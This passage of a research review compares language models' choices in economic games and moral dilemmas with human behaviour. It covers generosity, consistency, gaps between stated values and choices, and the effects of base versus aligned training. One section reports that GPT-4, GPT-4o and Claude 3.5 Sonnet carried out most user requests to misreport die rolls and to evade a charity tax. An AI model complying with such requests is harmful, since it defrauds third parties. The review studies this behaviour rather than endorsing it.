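Variance collapse partly explains the contrast. In the dictator game, the choices of all nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were exactly 25.8 points from the students' choices, very likely because the models all gave the same amount every time.

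That distance doesn't show whether the models were generous or selfish. The full sample of students gave an average of $26 out of $100, so a model that always kept everything would be about 26 points away. A model that always gave half would be slightly more than 24 points away, because some students gave more than half. For the same reason, the smaller errors in the right-hand column could come from predicting that people are more generous, more selfish or more varied than they are.

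The baseline also limits what the descriptions prove about conduct, because the students mostly played without real money and the models may have learned some of the results from earlier publications about MobLab. Still, the findings make it implausible that these models repeat a single move only because they predict that everybody plays that way.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* reports a less favourable result for eight models, several also from 2026. The researchers used two prompts for the centipede game, in which players either take most of a growing sum or let the game continue. One prompt told the model it was a participant in a behavioural experiment and asked what it preferred. The other told it it was an expert in predicting human decisions and asked what a participant would prefer.

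The answers varied more between models than between prompts. On average, the models' probability of taking the money differed from people's by 46 percentage points in the version where the final step divided the money equally, and by 32 points in the version where it left both players with nothing. In terms of the equation, the first bracket was small and the errors about people were large. Some models erred towards cooperation and others towards selfishness.

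The two prompts may have been too similar to separate knowledge from preference, because a model that plays a participant in an experiment is already imitating a person to some extent. A model that must name the most likely choice can also look too uniform even when its answers are correct, as with the yes-or-no questions about reporting a crime. The researchers also switched off reasoning, and three of the eight models passed a test of the rules less than a quarter of the time.

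### Different choices or a flattering picture?

The evidence doesn't support a single answer for all models. GPT-4 never kept everything itself but predicted that many people would, though it underestimated how many. Its own choice was more generous than the behavior it predicted. In the whistleblower study, several later models also made choices that differed from their predictions of what people would do. Without a record of real reporting, the accuracy of those predictions is unknown.

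How researchers ask for a prediction probably explains part of the disagreement between studies. A question about a typical person calls for a single answer, whereas a question about 1,000 people lets a model include the selfish ones. The subject may matter too. Novels and court reports often describe people who protect a guilty friend, and the whistleblower prompts mention the friendship. The instructions for a dictator game contain no such hint about why somebody might depart from the norm.

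GPT-4's answers follow the same order as the predictions Epley and Dunning's students made before the charity sale. The students expected to be more generous than their peers, and they also overestimated how generous their peers would be. A model could have learned this pattern from people who describe themselves as better than average and somewhat overrate others.

Capraro and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's overly optimistic predictions could come from the text it learned from, or from later training on human ratings, which may have rewarded a polite view of people. Comparing how well base and aligned models predict behavior can help separate these explanations. The error would matter to anyone who relied on such a forecast. If a fundraiser expected donors to give 42% of a sum and they gave 31%, the appeal would raise about a quarter less than planned.

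## Are models more consistent than people, and do they act as they say?

Language models repeat their answers more reliably than people do, and in one well-known test their choices also fit together better. But their choices often contradict the values they state. These results concern three kinds of consistency. *Repeatability* means giving the same answer each time a question is asked. *Coherence* means making choices that a single set of preferences could explain. *Word–choice agreement* means choosing what one's stated values imply. Suppose a model always says that fairness matters more than money, but keeps the whole $100 every time it plays the dictator game. Its answers are repeatable, and its choices are coherent because selfish preferences would explain them, but they contradict what it says.

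### Repeating an answer

People don't always give the same answer when they see a dilemma again. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked Americans to choose among four pieces of advice in about 110 everyday dilemmas, then showed them five of these again with the options in a different order. The participants chose the same option 69.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

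Models are more consistent than people largely because researchers often set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked several models 100 questions five times each. The answers were generally stable at a temperature of zero, but the open models' answers became notably less stable as the temperature rose.

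Rewording the question is a harder test, and the models in both studies mostly passed it. Xu and colleagues found that models generally kept their answer through five rephrasings, and that their answers about what to do were steadier than their opinions. Huang and colleagues also used five wordings, and found that the models' scores on a questionnaire about their own values varied by 9.3% of the average score, compared with 2.5% for the advice they chose in the dilemmas.

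### Fitting one set of preferences

Economists test coherence by looking for choices that contradict each other. Suppose somebody has 100 points to divide between themselves and a stranger. In one task, each point is worth $1 to the person dividing or 50 cents to the stranger. In another, it is worth 50 cents to the person dividing or $1 to the stranger. Here is how four different players might choose:

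| Player | First task: self / stranger | Second task: self / stranger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes their mind | $20 / $40 | $40 / $20 | 0.80 |
| Keeps everything | $100 / $0 | $50 / $0 | 1 |
| Makes both payments equal | $33 / $33 | $33 / $33 | 1 |
| Always gives away 50 points | $50 / $25 | $25 / $50 | 1 |

In the first task, the player who changes their mind could have kept $40 and given the stranger $20 using only 80 points. They kept $20 and gave $40, so they seem to prefer that division. But in the second task they kept $40 and gave $20, although their earlier choice would again have used only 80 points. No single set of preferences explains both choices, provided the player always wants to use the spare points. The player scores 0.80 because the contradiction disappears if the test ignores alternatives that need 80 points or more. The other three players never contradict themselves,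 so they score 1.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 such tasks with varying prices. One version involved dividing money with another person, and the others involved risky assets, payments now or in a month, and meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and also tested 347 people. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997 in all four areas and higher than people's.

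A high score doesn't require careful calculation. The last player in the table ignores the prices and still gets a perfect score, and would do so no matter how many tasks the experimenter added. A model that habitually splits points evenly would therefore look perfectly rational.

GPT-3.5's coherence also depended on how the questions were presented. Chen and colleagues usually stated prices in the form "1 point = X units". When they changed this to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget the same, the model's coherence score dropped significantly. It also dropped when the model had to pick from 11 listed options. Raising the temperature, or telling the model to act as an elderly person or a young child, made little difference.

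Andrews notes that the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a test with more of both might expose more contradictions. Andrews also reviews later research, which is less favourable to the models. Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as an expert, such as an economist, made its choices much less coherent. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested four basic rules of rational choice, including the rule that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. They found widespread violations, but fewer in models that reasoned for longer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results of tests like Chen and colleagues' as "prompt-, model-, version-, and domain-sensitive". GPT-3.5's score is therefore poor evidence that models in general are more coherent than people.

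A model's coherence also doesn't show whether it mirrors what people say or what they do. The player who keeps everything and the one who makes both payments equal both score perfectly on coherence. Andrews likewise warns that a model could satisfy every rule of rational choice while pursuing terrible goals.

### Do stated values predict the advice a model picks?

Huang and colleagues measured stated values with an established questionnaire, in which people rate how closely they resemble the person in each of 40 short descriptions. It covers ten values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power and tradition. To test which values guide choices, the researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write an action to express each value. They arranged the actions into 15,000 four-option questions. In one example, a separated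 mother complains that her son's father is introducing the boy to a new girlfriend without consulting her. The options include proposing a meeting about their agreement, insisting on her rights as a parent, and reminding him of their family traditions.

The analysis covers ten models and the 47 of 55 people who passed the attention checks. The correlation between how highly participants rated the ten values and how often they chose actions expressing them was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

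The models favoured almost exactly the same values overall, though they may have given different advice in some dilemmas. The correlation between any two models' choices was 0.99 or 1.00, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because most models answered all 15,000 questions while each person answered only about 110, so chance had more effect on the human results.

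The link between stated values and choices may be weak because some of the options are better advice than others. A mother who cherishes tradition might still see that lecturing her former partner about it would achieve little. If everybody mostly picked the most sensible option, their choices would reveal little about their values, and people and models would choose similarly. The average choices of people and models did have a correlation of 0.99. A failure to recognise the values can't explain the models' choices, because when Huang and colleagues told four models which value to look for, the models found the matching action 88.7% of the time.

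### What researchers counted as an action

Huang and colleagues treated picking a piece of written advice as acting on a value. Other studies of models' words and actions also compared one written answer with another.

Xu and colleagues wrote 1,225 pairs of questions with two options each. One pair first asks whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, then asks the model to choose between a competitive obstacle course and a team challenge as a summer camp counsellor. GPT-4 Turbo's two answers matched in 76% of pairs. The chat version of Llama 2 7B gave matching answers in 49%, which is no better than guessing. A model could also reach 76% by following its stated view in 52% of pairs and guessing in the rest, because half of its guesses would match. Some mismatches aren't contradictions, since a counsellor who believes in cooperation can still let children race for an afternoon.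 Xu and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show whether people would be more consistent than GPT-4 Turbo.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, varied the setting more widely. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values, and had a model write two actions for each combination, one that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models rated their agreement with each value and, separately, chose between the two actions. In one case, a model rejected social power as a value at work in India but chose to make decisions for its team and ensure that everyone met deadlines.

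The size of the gap between what models say and what they choose depends heavily on the measure. On Shen and colleagues' main measure, F1, which runs from 0 to 1, the models' averages ranged from about 0.18 to 0.56. These low scores leave out the cases in which a model endorsed a value and also acted on it, which were the majority. Across all cases, the models' words and choices disagreed only 14% to 19% of the time. By comparison, two sets of random answers that each rejected 30% of the values would disagree 42% of the time.

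*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) has a different measurement problem. It reports that 24 models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but chose the altruistic option only 65.6% of the time, and these figures measure different things. The first is an average rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted to a percentage. The second is the share of altruistic answers to 17 questions with two options, such as keeping all of $100 or donating all of it. Another question offers the choice of swimming out to a drowning stranger, and someone can rate their own altruism at six out of seven without promising to do that. The gap between the two figures depends on how hard the dilemmas are, so harder ones would have made the same models look more hypocritical.

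Andric first tried questions with a balanced third option, but every model chose it every time, so the final version left that option out. Andric also told the models that they were advising a friend, and acknowledges that this measures the altruism they recommend to others. Models can be less generous when advising than when acting for themselves, as several were in the ultimatum game.

Comparing the models with each other is safer because they all took the same two tests. Grok 4 Fast claimed 89% altruism but chose the altruistic option 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed 81% and chose it 85% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B understated its altruism, claiming 45% but choosing the altruistic option 62% of the time. Across all 24 models, the correlation between claims and choices was 0.36, too weak to rule out chance with so few models.

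In an early study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 how much considerations such as unfairness matter to right and wrong. The models also rated how wrong 68 specific acts were, such as copying a classmate's answers in a final exam. The study treated these ratings as the models' "action", although the models never had to choose what to do. Within each questionnaire, the models' answers were generally about as consistent as people's. But the abstract values explained at most about 10% of the variation in the models' ratings of specific acts, compared with 17% to 38% among people. Nunes and colleagues concluded that the models behaved as hypocrites.

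That conclusion is doubtful because the researchers treated each run of a model as a separate participant. Among people, the analysis tests whether those who care more about fairness also condemn cheating more strongly. If a model strongly endorsed fairness and strongly condemned cheating in every run, there would be no variation for its values to explain, so the analysis would make it look completely hypocritical even though it had never contradicted itself.

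### Is the gap copied from people?

People often fail to live up to their words because doing so means spending money, making an effort or giving up comfort. Neither the models in these studies nor the people who answered Huang and colleagues' dilemmas had to make such sacrifices. The human correlation of 0.41 is therefore between two things people profess, their general values and the advice they favour, and doesn't measure how far their conduct departs from either.

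A model could still have learned this smaller human gap from text, which contains both people's descriptions of themselves and their advice to others. Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the models' average answers correlated with people's at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 in the dilemmas. The models therefore roughly reproduced both sets of human answers that the gap is measured between.

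Other results fit this explanation less well. If models had all copied the same gap between what people say and what they do, their words and choices should differ in similar ways. But in 1,385 of GPT-3.5's 1,421 mismatches in Shen and colleagues' study, the model rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite, endorsing a value and then choosing against it in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. *The Personality Illusion* reports that models' self-reported personality traits don't reliably predict their behaviour, and that the links that do exist often differ from those in people.

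Sensitivity to wording is another possible cause. Suppose a model has a settled view on every issue, but an irrelevant detail of the wording reverses its answer 10% of the time. If it answers one question about its values and another about what to do, the two answers will disagree when exactly one of them is reversed:

2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18%

A model whose view never changed could still produce GPT-4 Turbo's 24% of mismatches in Xu and colleagues' test if 14% of its answers came out as the opposite of that view. A researcher who saw only the mismatches might conclude that the model doesn't act as it says.

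Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found that minor changes to a prompt could often reverse the choices of models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But some of their changes were not minor. They asked in one prompt whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and in a later version described a self-driving car that must hit two people to save five. Someone could reasonably answer the two differently. They also asked whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, then had the model choose a partner as "Peter" or "Kate". A mismatch there could simply mean that the model predicts one thing about people and chooses another for the character.

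Wording probably doesn't explain everything. Xu and colleagues' models mostly gave the same answer when the researchers rephrased a question. Shen and colleagues averaged each answer over eight wordings, which should cancel out many accidental reversals.

The models may also have learned what to say and what to do separately. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained several models to reverse their stated opinions and checked whether their choices in matching situations changed too. They also trained the models to reverse their choices and checked their opinions. The trained answers changed much more than the untrained ones, and a substantial share of the untrained answers moved in the wrong direction. A person who sincerely changed their mind about competition would probably plan different activities for the children, but these models often changed their opinions without changing their choices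 to match. The models were small, with six or seven billion parameters, so larger ones might connect opinions and choices better.

### Cheating on somebody else's behalf

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger comparison with human conduct because its participants played for real money. In one task, they saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a one and up to six cents for a six, so anyone could earn more by reporting sixes. About 95% of people who reported their own rolls did so honestly, perhaps partly because the die appeared on a screen, which gave them less privacy than a physical die would.

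People were less honest when they could leave the reporting to a simple computer program, and the less explicit their instructions had to be, the more of them cheated. About 75% remained honest if they had to specify which number the program should report for each roll. About half remained honest if they chose example data to train the program, and about 15% did if they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

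Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for an agent, either a person or a language model, that would report the rolls for them. When the instructions asked for honesty, both kinds of agent overwhelmingly complied. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Many of the human agents reported the rolls honestly instead, even though following the instructions would have earned them more.

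The researchers found the same difference in a second task, in which people earned money and then had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people complied with about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The models complied with about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. They may have complied less often in the tax task because tax evasion is a familiar offence, while misreporting a die roll for a few cents could look like a game.

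In these tasks, the models behaved worse than people. They would have refused most of the requests if they had mirrored human conduct, and nearly all of them if they had mirrored the view that cheating is wrong. Obedience explains the results better, since the models were as honest or dishonest as the user wanted. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, and the models had no self-image to protect, whereas people give up money to stay honest partly to protect theirs.

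The models' responses to warnings also suggest obedience, because a direct order influenced most of them more than a moral principle did. When Köbis and colleagues added a reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity", only GPT-4 refused most of the requests in the die task. The other three models usually kept cheating even after a reminder that misreporting the roll was dishonest. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message worked best. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often.

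## Does the difference come from text or from later training?

The obedience that Köbis and colleagues observed in the die task almost certainly comes from later training, because a base model is trained only to continue text, not to follow a user's instructions. The source of models' generosity is harder to identify and has three main explanations.

According to the *text explanation*, people write more about how they should behave than about how they do, so a base model leans towards professed morality even before later training. According to the *training explanation*, text contains both ideals and accounts of conduct, and later training makes a model more likely to express the ideals because the people who write and rate answers prefer them. According to the *speaker explanation*, a model answers as whoever seems to be talking, so it expresses ideals when it answers as a helpful assistant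 and would answer differently as somebody else.

| Explanation | A base model continuing ordinary text | Two kinds of later training on one base model | A different speaker in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Already gives more than people do | Similar choices | Similar choices |
| Later training | Gives about as much as people do | Possibly very different choices | No clear prediction |
| Speaker | Depends on who seems to be writing | Similar choices if both answer as an assistant | Very different choices |

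The explanations can also be true together. Later training might raise generosity mainly by giving the model a permanent speaker.

### What does text contain?

Novels, news reports and anonymous confessions describe bad conduct at length, and economists have published how many people keep all the money in dictator games. Models have evidently learned some of this, since o3-mini predicted that people would protect a best friend who had committed a burglary.

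GPT-4 split the money equally in Mei and colleagues' study, but it can be selfish when it plays a fictional character. Gabriel Abrams, a high-school student, had it play the dictator game as 148 literary characters from the 17th to the 21st century. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Behavioral Economics and ChatGPT*, 28% of the characters' 888 decisions were selfish, compared with 51% of human decisions. The rate was 41% for characters from the 17th century and 21% for those from the 21st.

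Few novels include a dictator game, so the 28% comes from GPT-4's predictions of what each character would do and doesn't measure how selfish fiction is. GPT-4's own tendency to share may have influenced those predictions. The decline over the centuries could reflect a change in fiction, or just which old characters have remained famous.

Even if text describes every kind of conduct, it may not do so in proportion to how often each occurs. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) cites evidence that base models overestimate how often rare actions happen relative to common ones, a sign of *reporting bias*, the tendency of people to write about what is unusual. For example, someone who gives a stranger all their money is more likely to be written about than someone who keeps it. This could explain why GPT-4 overestimated how many people give everything away in the dictator game, though later training could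 have caused the same error.

Text also seems to teach models what people want from life. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories that differed in income, age at death, family, work and other details, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs. Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life about 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered directly, and about 68% when it reasoned first. The researchers collected the model's answers before publishing the human results, so it couldn't have learned them.

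GPT-5.4 has an advantage partly because its choices are more consistent than people's. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time, the rate expected if they answered at random in 30% of cases. People also differ in taste, and Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in a typical pair, 20% of people truly prefer the less popular life. A model that reliably picks the more popular life therefore predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. But the people in the study were choosing for themselves, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would beat a person trying to predict somebody else's choice.

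Still, the model had learned more than which lives sound pleasant. The researchers used the choices to calculate how much income people would give up for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its trade-offs were within 50% of the human ones.

All of these choices were hypothetical, since nobody received the life they picked. Abdel Haq and colleagues note that people may say relationships matter more than income and then take the higher-paying job. They suggest that writing, such as obituaries and online threads about career regret, can sometimes reveal preferences better than behavior does, because temptation and inattention distort behavior. If that is right, text is a good source for what people want on reflection, which is closer to what they profess than to what they do. The study can't show whether GPT-5.4 learned this from text or from later training,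 because the researchers tested no base models, fearing that one might not answer two-option questions consistently.

### Do base models know more about conduct?

Shapira and colleagues made the largest comparison of base and aligned models, with 120 pairs and 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. Each prompt described the rules, the participant's role and the game so far, then ended with an unfinished line of data in which the next word had to be the decision. In each pair, the model whose probabilities for the possible decisions correlated more strongly with what people did was counted as the winner.

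The researchers left out a pair if either model put too little probability on the possible decisions, or if neither predicted people even moderately well. This left 235 of the 480 possible comparisons in repeated games, and the base model predicted people better in 213 of them. The last two rows of the table come from separate sets of human data.

| Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
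|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum that shrinks each round | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to believe a seller, over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Haggling over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, over ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| One-round games with two options per player | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues attribute the base models' success to behaviour that evaluators wouldn't endorse but people often show, such as bluffing and retaliation. The difference between rounds supports this. In the first round of bargaining, before anyone had a reason to retaliate, the aligned model predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 pairs and the aligned model in 4. A general loss of ability can't explain the aligned models' failures, because they predicted better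 than the base models in one-round games and lotteries.

The people in the repeated games were playing against language models, usually without knowing it, so some of their reactions may be specific to how models play. But base models predicted retaliation better than aligned models did, which is strong evidence against an extreme version of the text explanation, in which text records only ideals.

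### Does alignment make models expect too much kindness?

Shapira and colleagues measured how closely the models' predictions matched the Nash equilibrium. In one-round games, the aligned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with it, compared with 0.28 for the base models. In a prisoner's dilemma, a prediction closer to equilibrium is further from what people morally approve of. The study therefore doesn't establish that base models reflect how people behave while aligned models reflect only how people morally should behave.

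The way the researchers scored predictions also can't reveal excessive optimism, because a correlation ignores whether the predictions are too high overall. In this invented example, people accept the first and third of four offers:

| | Offer 1 | Offer 2 | Offer 3 | Offer 4 | Average | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | Yes | No | Yes | No | 50% | |
| Model A's prediction | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 1 |
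| Model B's prediction | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Model A predicts far too much acceptance but gets a perfect score, while Model B gets the average exactly right and scores zero. An aligned model could therefore score lower than its base model without predicting that people will be any kinder, or score higher while predicting that they will be much kinder.

The study also doesn't include a dictator game, and its results don't clearly indicate how well aligned models would predict one. In its one-round games, both players choose at the same time and each player's result depends on both choices. If the pattern carried over to dictator games, aligned models would predict them *better*, because a dictator game has only one round and appears in many textbooks. But Shapira and colleagues think aligned models do well where people behave roughly as theory prescribes, and dictators, who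 give 28% on average, follow neither the selfish solution nor the equal split.

Base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and haggling even when the researchers explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would do. So the ambiguity of the usual prompt can't explain the result. That prompt leaves the participant's decision blank, and an aligned model might fill in what it would choose itself instead of predicting the participant's choice.

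### Direct comparisons of generosity

Few studies have compared how much base models and their aligned versions give in a dictator game. In the closest, an older study called *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) gave GPT-3 models short stories in which someone could propose a generous, equal or stingy split. Larger models chose equal splits more often if they had been trained to follow instructions, but size made little difference among models without that training. Chan and colleagues conclude that instruction training plays a crucial role.

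The results don't fully support that conclusion. A flat trend shows that large base models made much the same choices as small ones, but not that those choices were stingy. Some of the stories also contained hints about the answer. In one, Charles is wealthy and wants to share his money to help Jeremy, an old friend in financial trouble.

In Teo's more recent public goods game, Qwen's assistant versions contributed more in the first round than its base versions did, which also fits the training explanation. But this result comes from a single family of models, and a player can have selfish reasons to contribute in the first of several rounds.

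In moral scenarios, the best evidence that later training makes the difference concerns two biases, one towards inaction and one towards answering "no". Cheung and colleagues found both in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in its base version. Dolan reports that Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Further training therefore doesn't always produce these biases, and training for conversation is the likelier cause. Dolan also mentions a suggestion that training for conversation made the models more altruistic than people, but the reported comparison of versions covers only the two biases.

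*DailyDilemmas* (2024) found fewer differences. In everyday dilemmas, choices by the aligned version of Llama 3 70B favored positive emotions more than those by the base version, but the two were similar in most other respects. The researchers had also hoped to compare versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral, but those base models couldn't answer the dilemmas properly, which probably helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

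### The same text with different training

Researchers can compare two assistants built from the same base model without testing the base model itself. Any difference between the assistants must come from later training. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant with Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same eight-billion-parameter base model.

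In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will receive a bonus, which pays for Dana's job, if the average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes. The true figure is 38. Reblitz-Richardson asked each model which option Dana should choose and, in a separate conversation, told the model that it was Dana and had to choose. Another version of each scenario removed the pressure. The measure compares the probability of the wrong option in all four cases:

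effect of pressure = (acting − judging, with pressure) − (acting − judging, without pressure)

For OLMo 3, another Ai2 model, the gap between the probabilities for acting and judging in a selected set of scenarios was about 18 percentage points with pressure (44% and 26%) and 12 without it (28% and 16%), so pressure widened the gap by about 6 points. Over the full set of 586 scenarios, pressure widened it by 2.8 points for Meta's assistant and 0.1 for Tulu 3. The difference between these two models is small but statistically clear, and both learned from the same text before they became assistants.

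This supports the view that later training matters, but not that it always selects ideals, since one of the two assistants acted worse under pressure than it judged it should. The experiment can't show whether Meta's training created the gap between judgment and action or Ai2's removed one. Reblitz-Richardson found no gap in the base model but doesn't trust that result, because a base model can only be tested in plain text. When OLMo 3's assistant version faced the no-pressure scenarios in plain text instead of its usual chat format, it seemed more cautious when acting than when judging, the reverse of its behaviour in a chat.

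The same problem could affect any comparison of base and aligned models, including the one by Shapira and colleagues. They repeated it with both kinds of model in plain text, and again with both in the chat format. Each time, the base models won about five times as often as the aligned ones, so the format is unlikely to explain their main result.

Other studies confirm that the effect of later training depends on its content. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model that had learned compassion for animals in an earlier stage of training scored 60.2% on 30 questions about it. After training on examples of helpful answers, it scored 35.7%, perhaps because a model trained simply to answer the question is less likely to mention the animals. Training on programming examples instead left the score statistically unchanged, at 65.2%. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined conflicts between cultural norms and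 personal preferences. Instruction training shifted Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards favouring preferences, and shifted DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norms.

The examples a model imitates may matter more than the preference ratings used in later training. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the positions small Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration. These positions shifted while the models were learning from examples, and depended on which set of examples the researchers used. Later training on preferences changed them little. Reblitz-Richardson similarly found no effect of pressure in Tulu 3 after its first stage of training, in which it imitated examples.

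Training on preferences sometimes has a stronger effect. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that this training generally moved larger models' reasoning towards moral rules and away from consequences. The smallest model, with three billion parameters, moved the other way.

Developers can also deliberately change how a model plays money games. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a fairly small set of examples to act as either a self-interested or a moral player, and its estimated preferences shifted substantially. This result shows that later training can easily alter a model's generosity, but not that ordinary assistant training does.

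### What later training inherits

An experiment on reasoning errors gives strong evidence that the original training text has an influence. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two base models that had developed different biases after instruction training and trained each on the other's instruction data. Across 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. If the instruction data had caused the biases, the models should have swapped them.

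The biases were often not visible until later training. One test measured whether a model accepts an argument more readily because its conclusion is believable, on a scale from −1 to 1. The base models scored 0.04 and −0.03, close to no bias. After their original instruction training, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Later training seems to have brought out tendencies that already differed between the base models. If generosity works the same way, an assistant's generosity could come from a base model that appeared no more generous than people. This is only an analogy, because these biases mostly concern judgment and decision-making rather than morality.

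Models also learn moral concepts before they become assistants. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 base and aligned models. The models distinguished care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in ways that matched people's labels for Reddit posts. This structure arose from learning to predict text, and later training altered parts of it. A base model can thus recognise fairness, but people who recognise fairness can still act unfairly, so this doesn't tell us how the model would divide $100.

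### Who is speaking?

Changing one word in the prompt can affect a model's generosity more than most of these training differences affected its choices. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant divide $100. It gave away 46.4% when it was assigned no character, 49.1% as "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% as "a selfish decision maker". With no character, it gave nearly as much as it did as the generous one, which is what the speaker explanation predicts.

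*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) found a stronger contrast in GPT models, which consistently gave nothing when playing selfish or competitive characters and shared when playing cooperative ones. Chan and colleagues found that telling the largest GPT-3 model to be wise, altruistic or tough but fair made little difference, while telling it to be a game theorist sharply reduced equal splits. By default, the model apparently played a fair-minded person.

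Zhang and colleagues also looked inside Llama for the source of the contrast. They identified patterns of internal activity that differed between the generous and selfish prompts, then replaced some of one prompt's patterns with the other's. Replacing one group of patterns lowered the generous character's gifts by 10.3 percentage points, even though the prompt still called it generous. Later training had evidently not erased the model's capacity for selfish choices.

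The normal speaker is not generous in every game. As the investor in a trust game, the same Llama model sent only 16.4% of its money when it had no character. An ideal speaker who shares almost equally with a stranger should presumably send more. The model may have learned a different answer for each game, including an equal split as the familiar answer to questions about dividing money.

These experiments used aligned models, so they can't show whether later training caused the generosity or whether the question alone would make a model write as a generous speaker. Researchers could test this by having a base model continue three texts about dividing $100: a conversation with a helpful assistant, an anonymous confession, and the record of a paid experiment. If the base model shared equally only in the conversation, writing as a helpful assistant would be enough to produce the generosity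 without later training. If it shared equally in all three, the explanation that the difference comes from text would look much stronger. If it kept as much as people do even in the conversation, while its aligned version shared equally, later training would be the most likely cause.

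## Can personas, interviews or behavioural data make models reproduce conduct?

If a model's choices depend on who seems to be speaking, researchers may be able to make it act like real people by telling it more about them or by training it on what people did. These methods clearly improve predictions of people's opinions. When money is at stake, some methods bring the average or spread of the model's choices closer to that of people's choices, but none reliably predicts what a particular person will do.

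A simulation can match people's average gift, the spread of their gifts, each individual's gift, or the way gifts change with the situation, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For instance, a model can match the average and the spread by predicting the right number of generous and selfish people, but still be wrong about which people are which.

### Telling the model who it is

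*Persona prompting* means describing a character for the model to play. It works well when the description states what the character wants. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, had a model choose between two fixed divisions of money while playing a character who cared only about fairness, the players' combined payoff, or the character's own payoff. The model's choices matched the characters. But a researcher simulating a 45-year-old nurse doesn't know how selfish she is, and would need to know that to write such a prompt.

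Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, tested the kind of descriptions of people that researchers usually have. Ten models, including GPT-4o, each played 10,000 dictator games with a randomly drawn age, gender, education, income, occupation and personality type. Ma also varied the situation, such as whether the players were friends and whether they would meet afterwards. Most models' gifts still clustered at nothing and half the money. People's gifts also peak at these amounts but are more spread out. In the meta-analysis by Engel that Ma uses as a baseline, only 36% of people give nothing and 17% give exactly half.

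Ma then checked whether each trait and circumstance changed the models' gifts in the same direction as people's. Human studies agree on a direction for 12 of the 14 factors. Llama 3.1 405B matched ten of these, and GPT-4o matched two, both concerning the situation. GPT-4o gave more when the players were going to meet and less when the rules also allowed it to take money, but none of the demographic or personality traits in the comparison significantly changed its gifts. Similarly, among the other models, eight of the ten gave more before a meeting, but only four reproduced the human difference between men and women, and none reproduced the effect of age.

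Some of the low scores are partly due to small samples. Ma excluded games in which a model miscalculated the payoffs, which removed about 95% of the smallest Qwen model's games. The count also ignores the size of each difference, so a model scores the same whether it gives friends one percentage point more or 20 points more.

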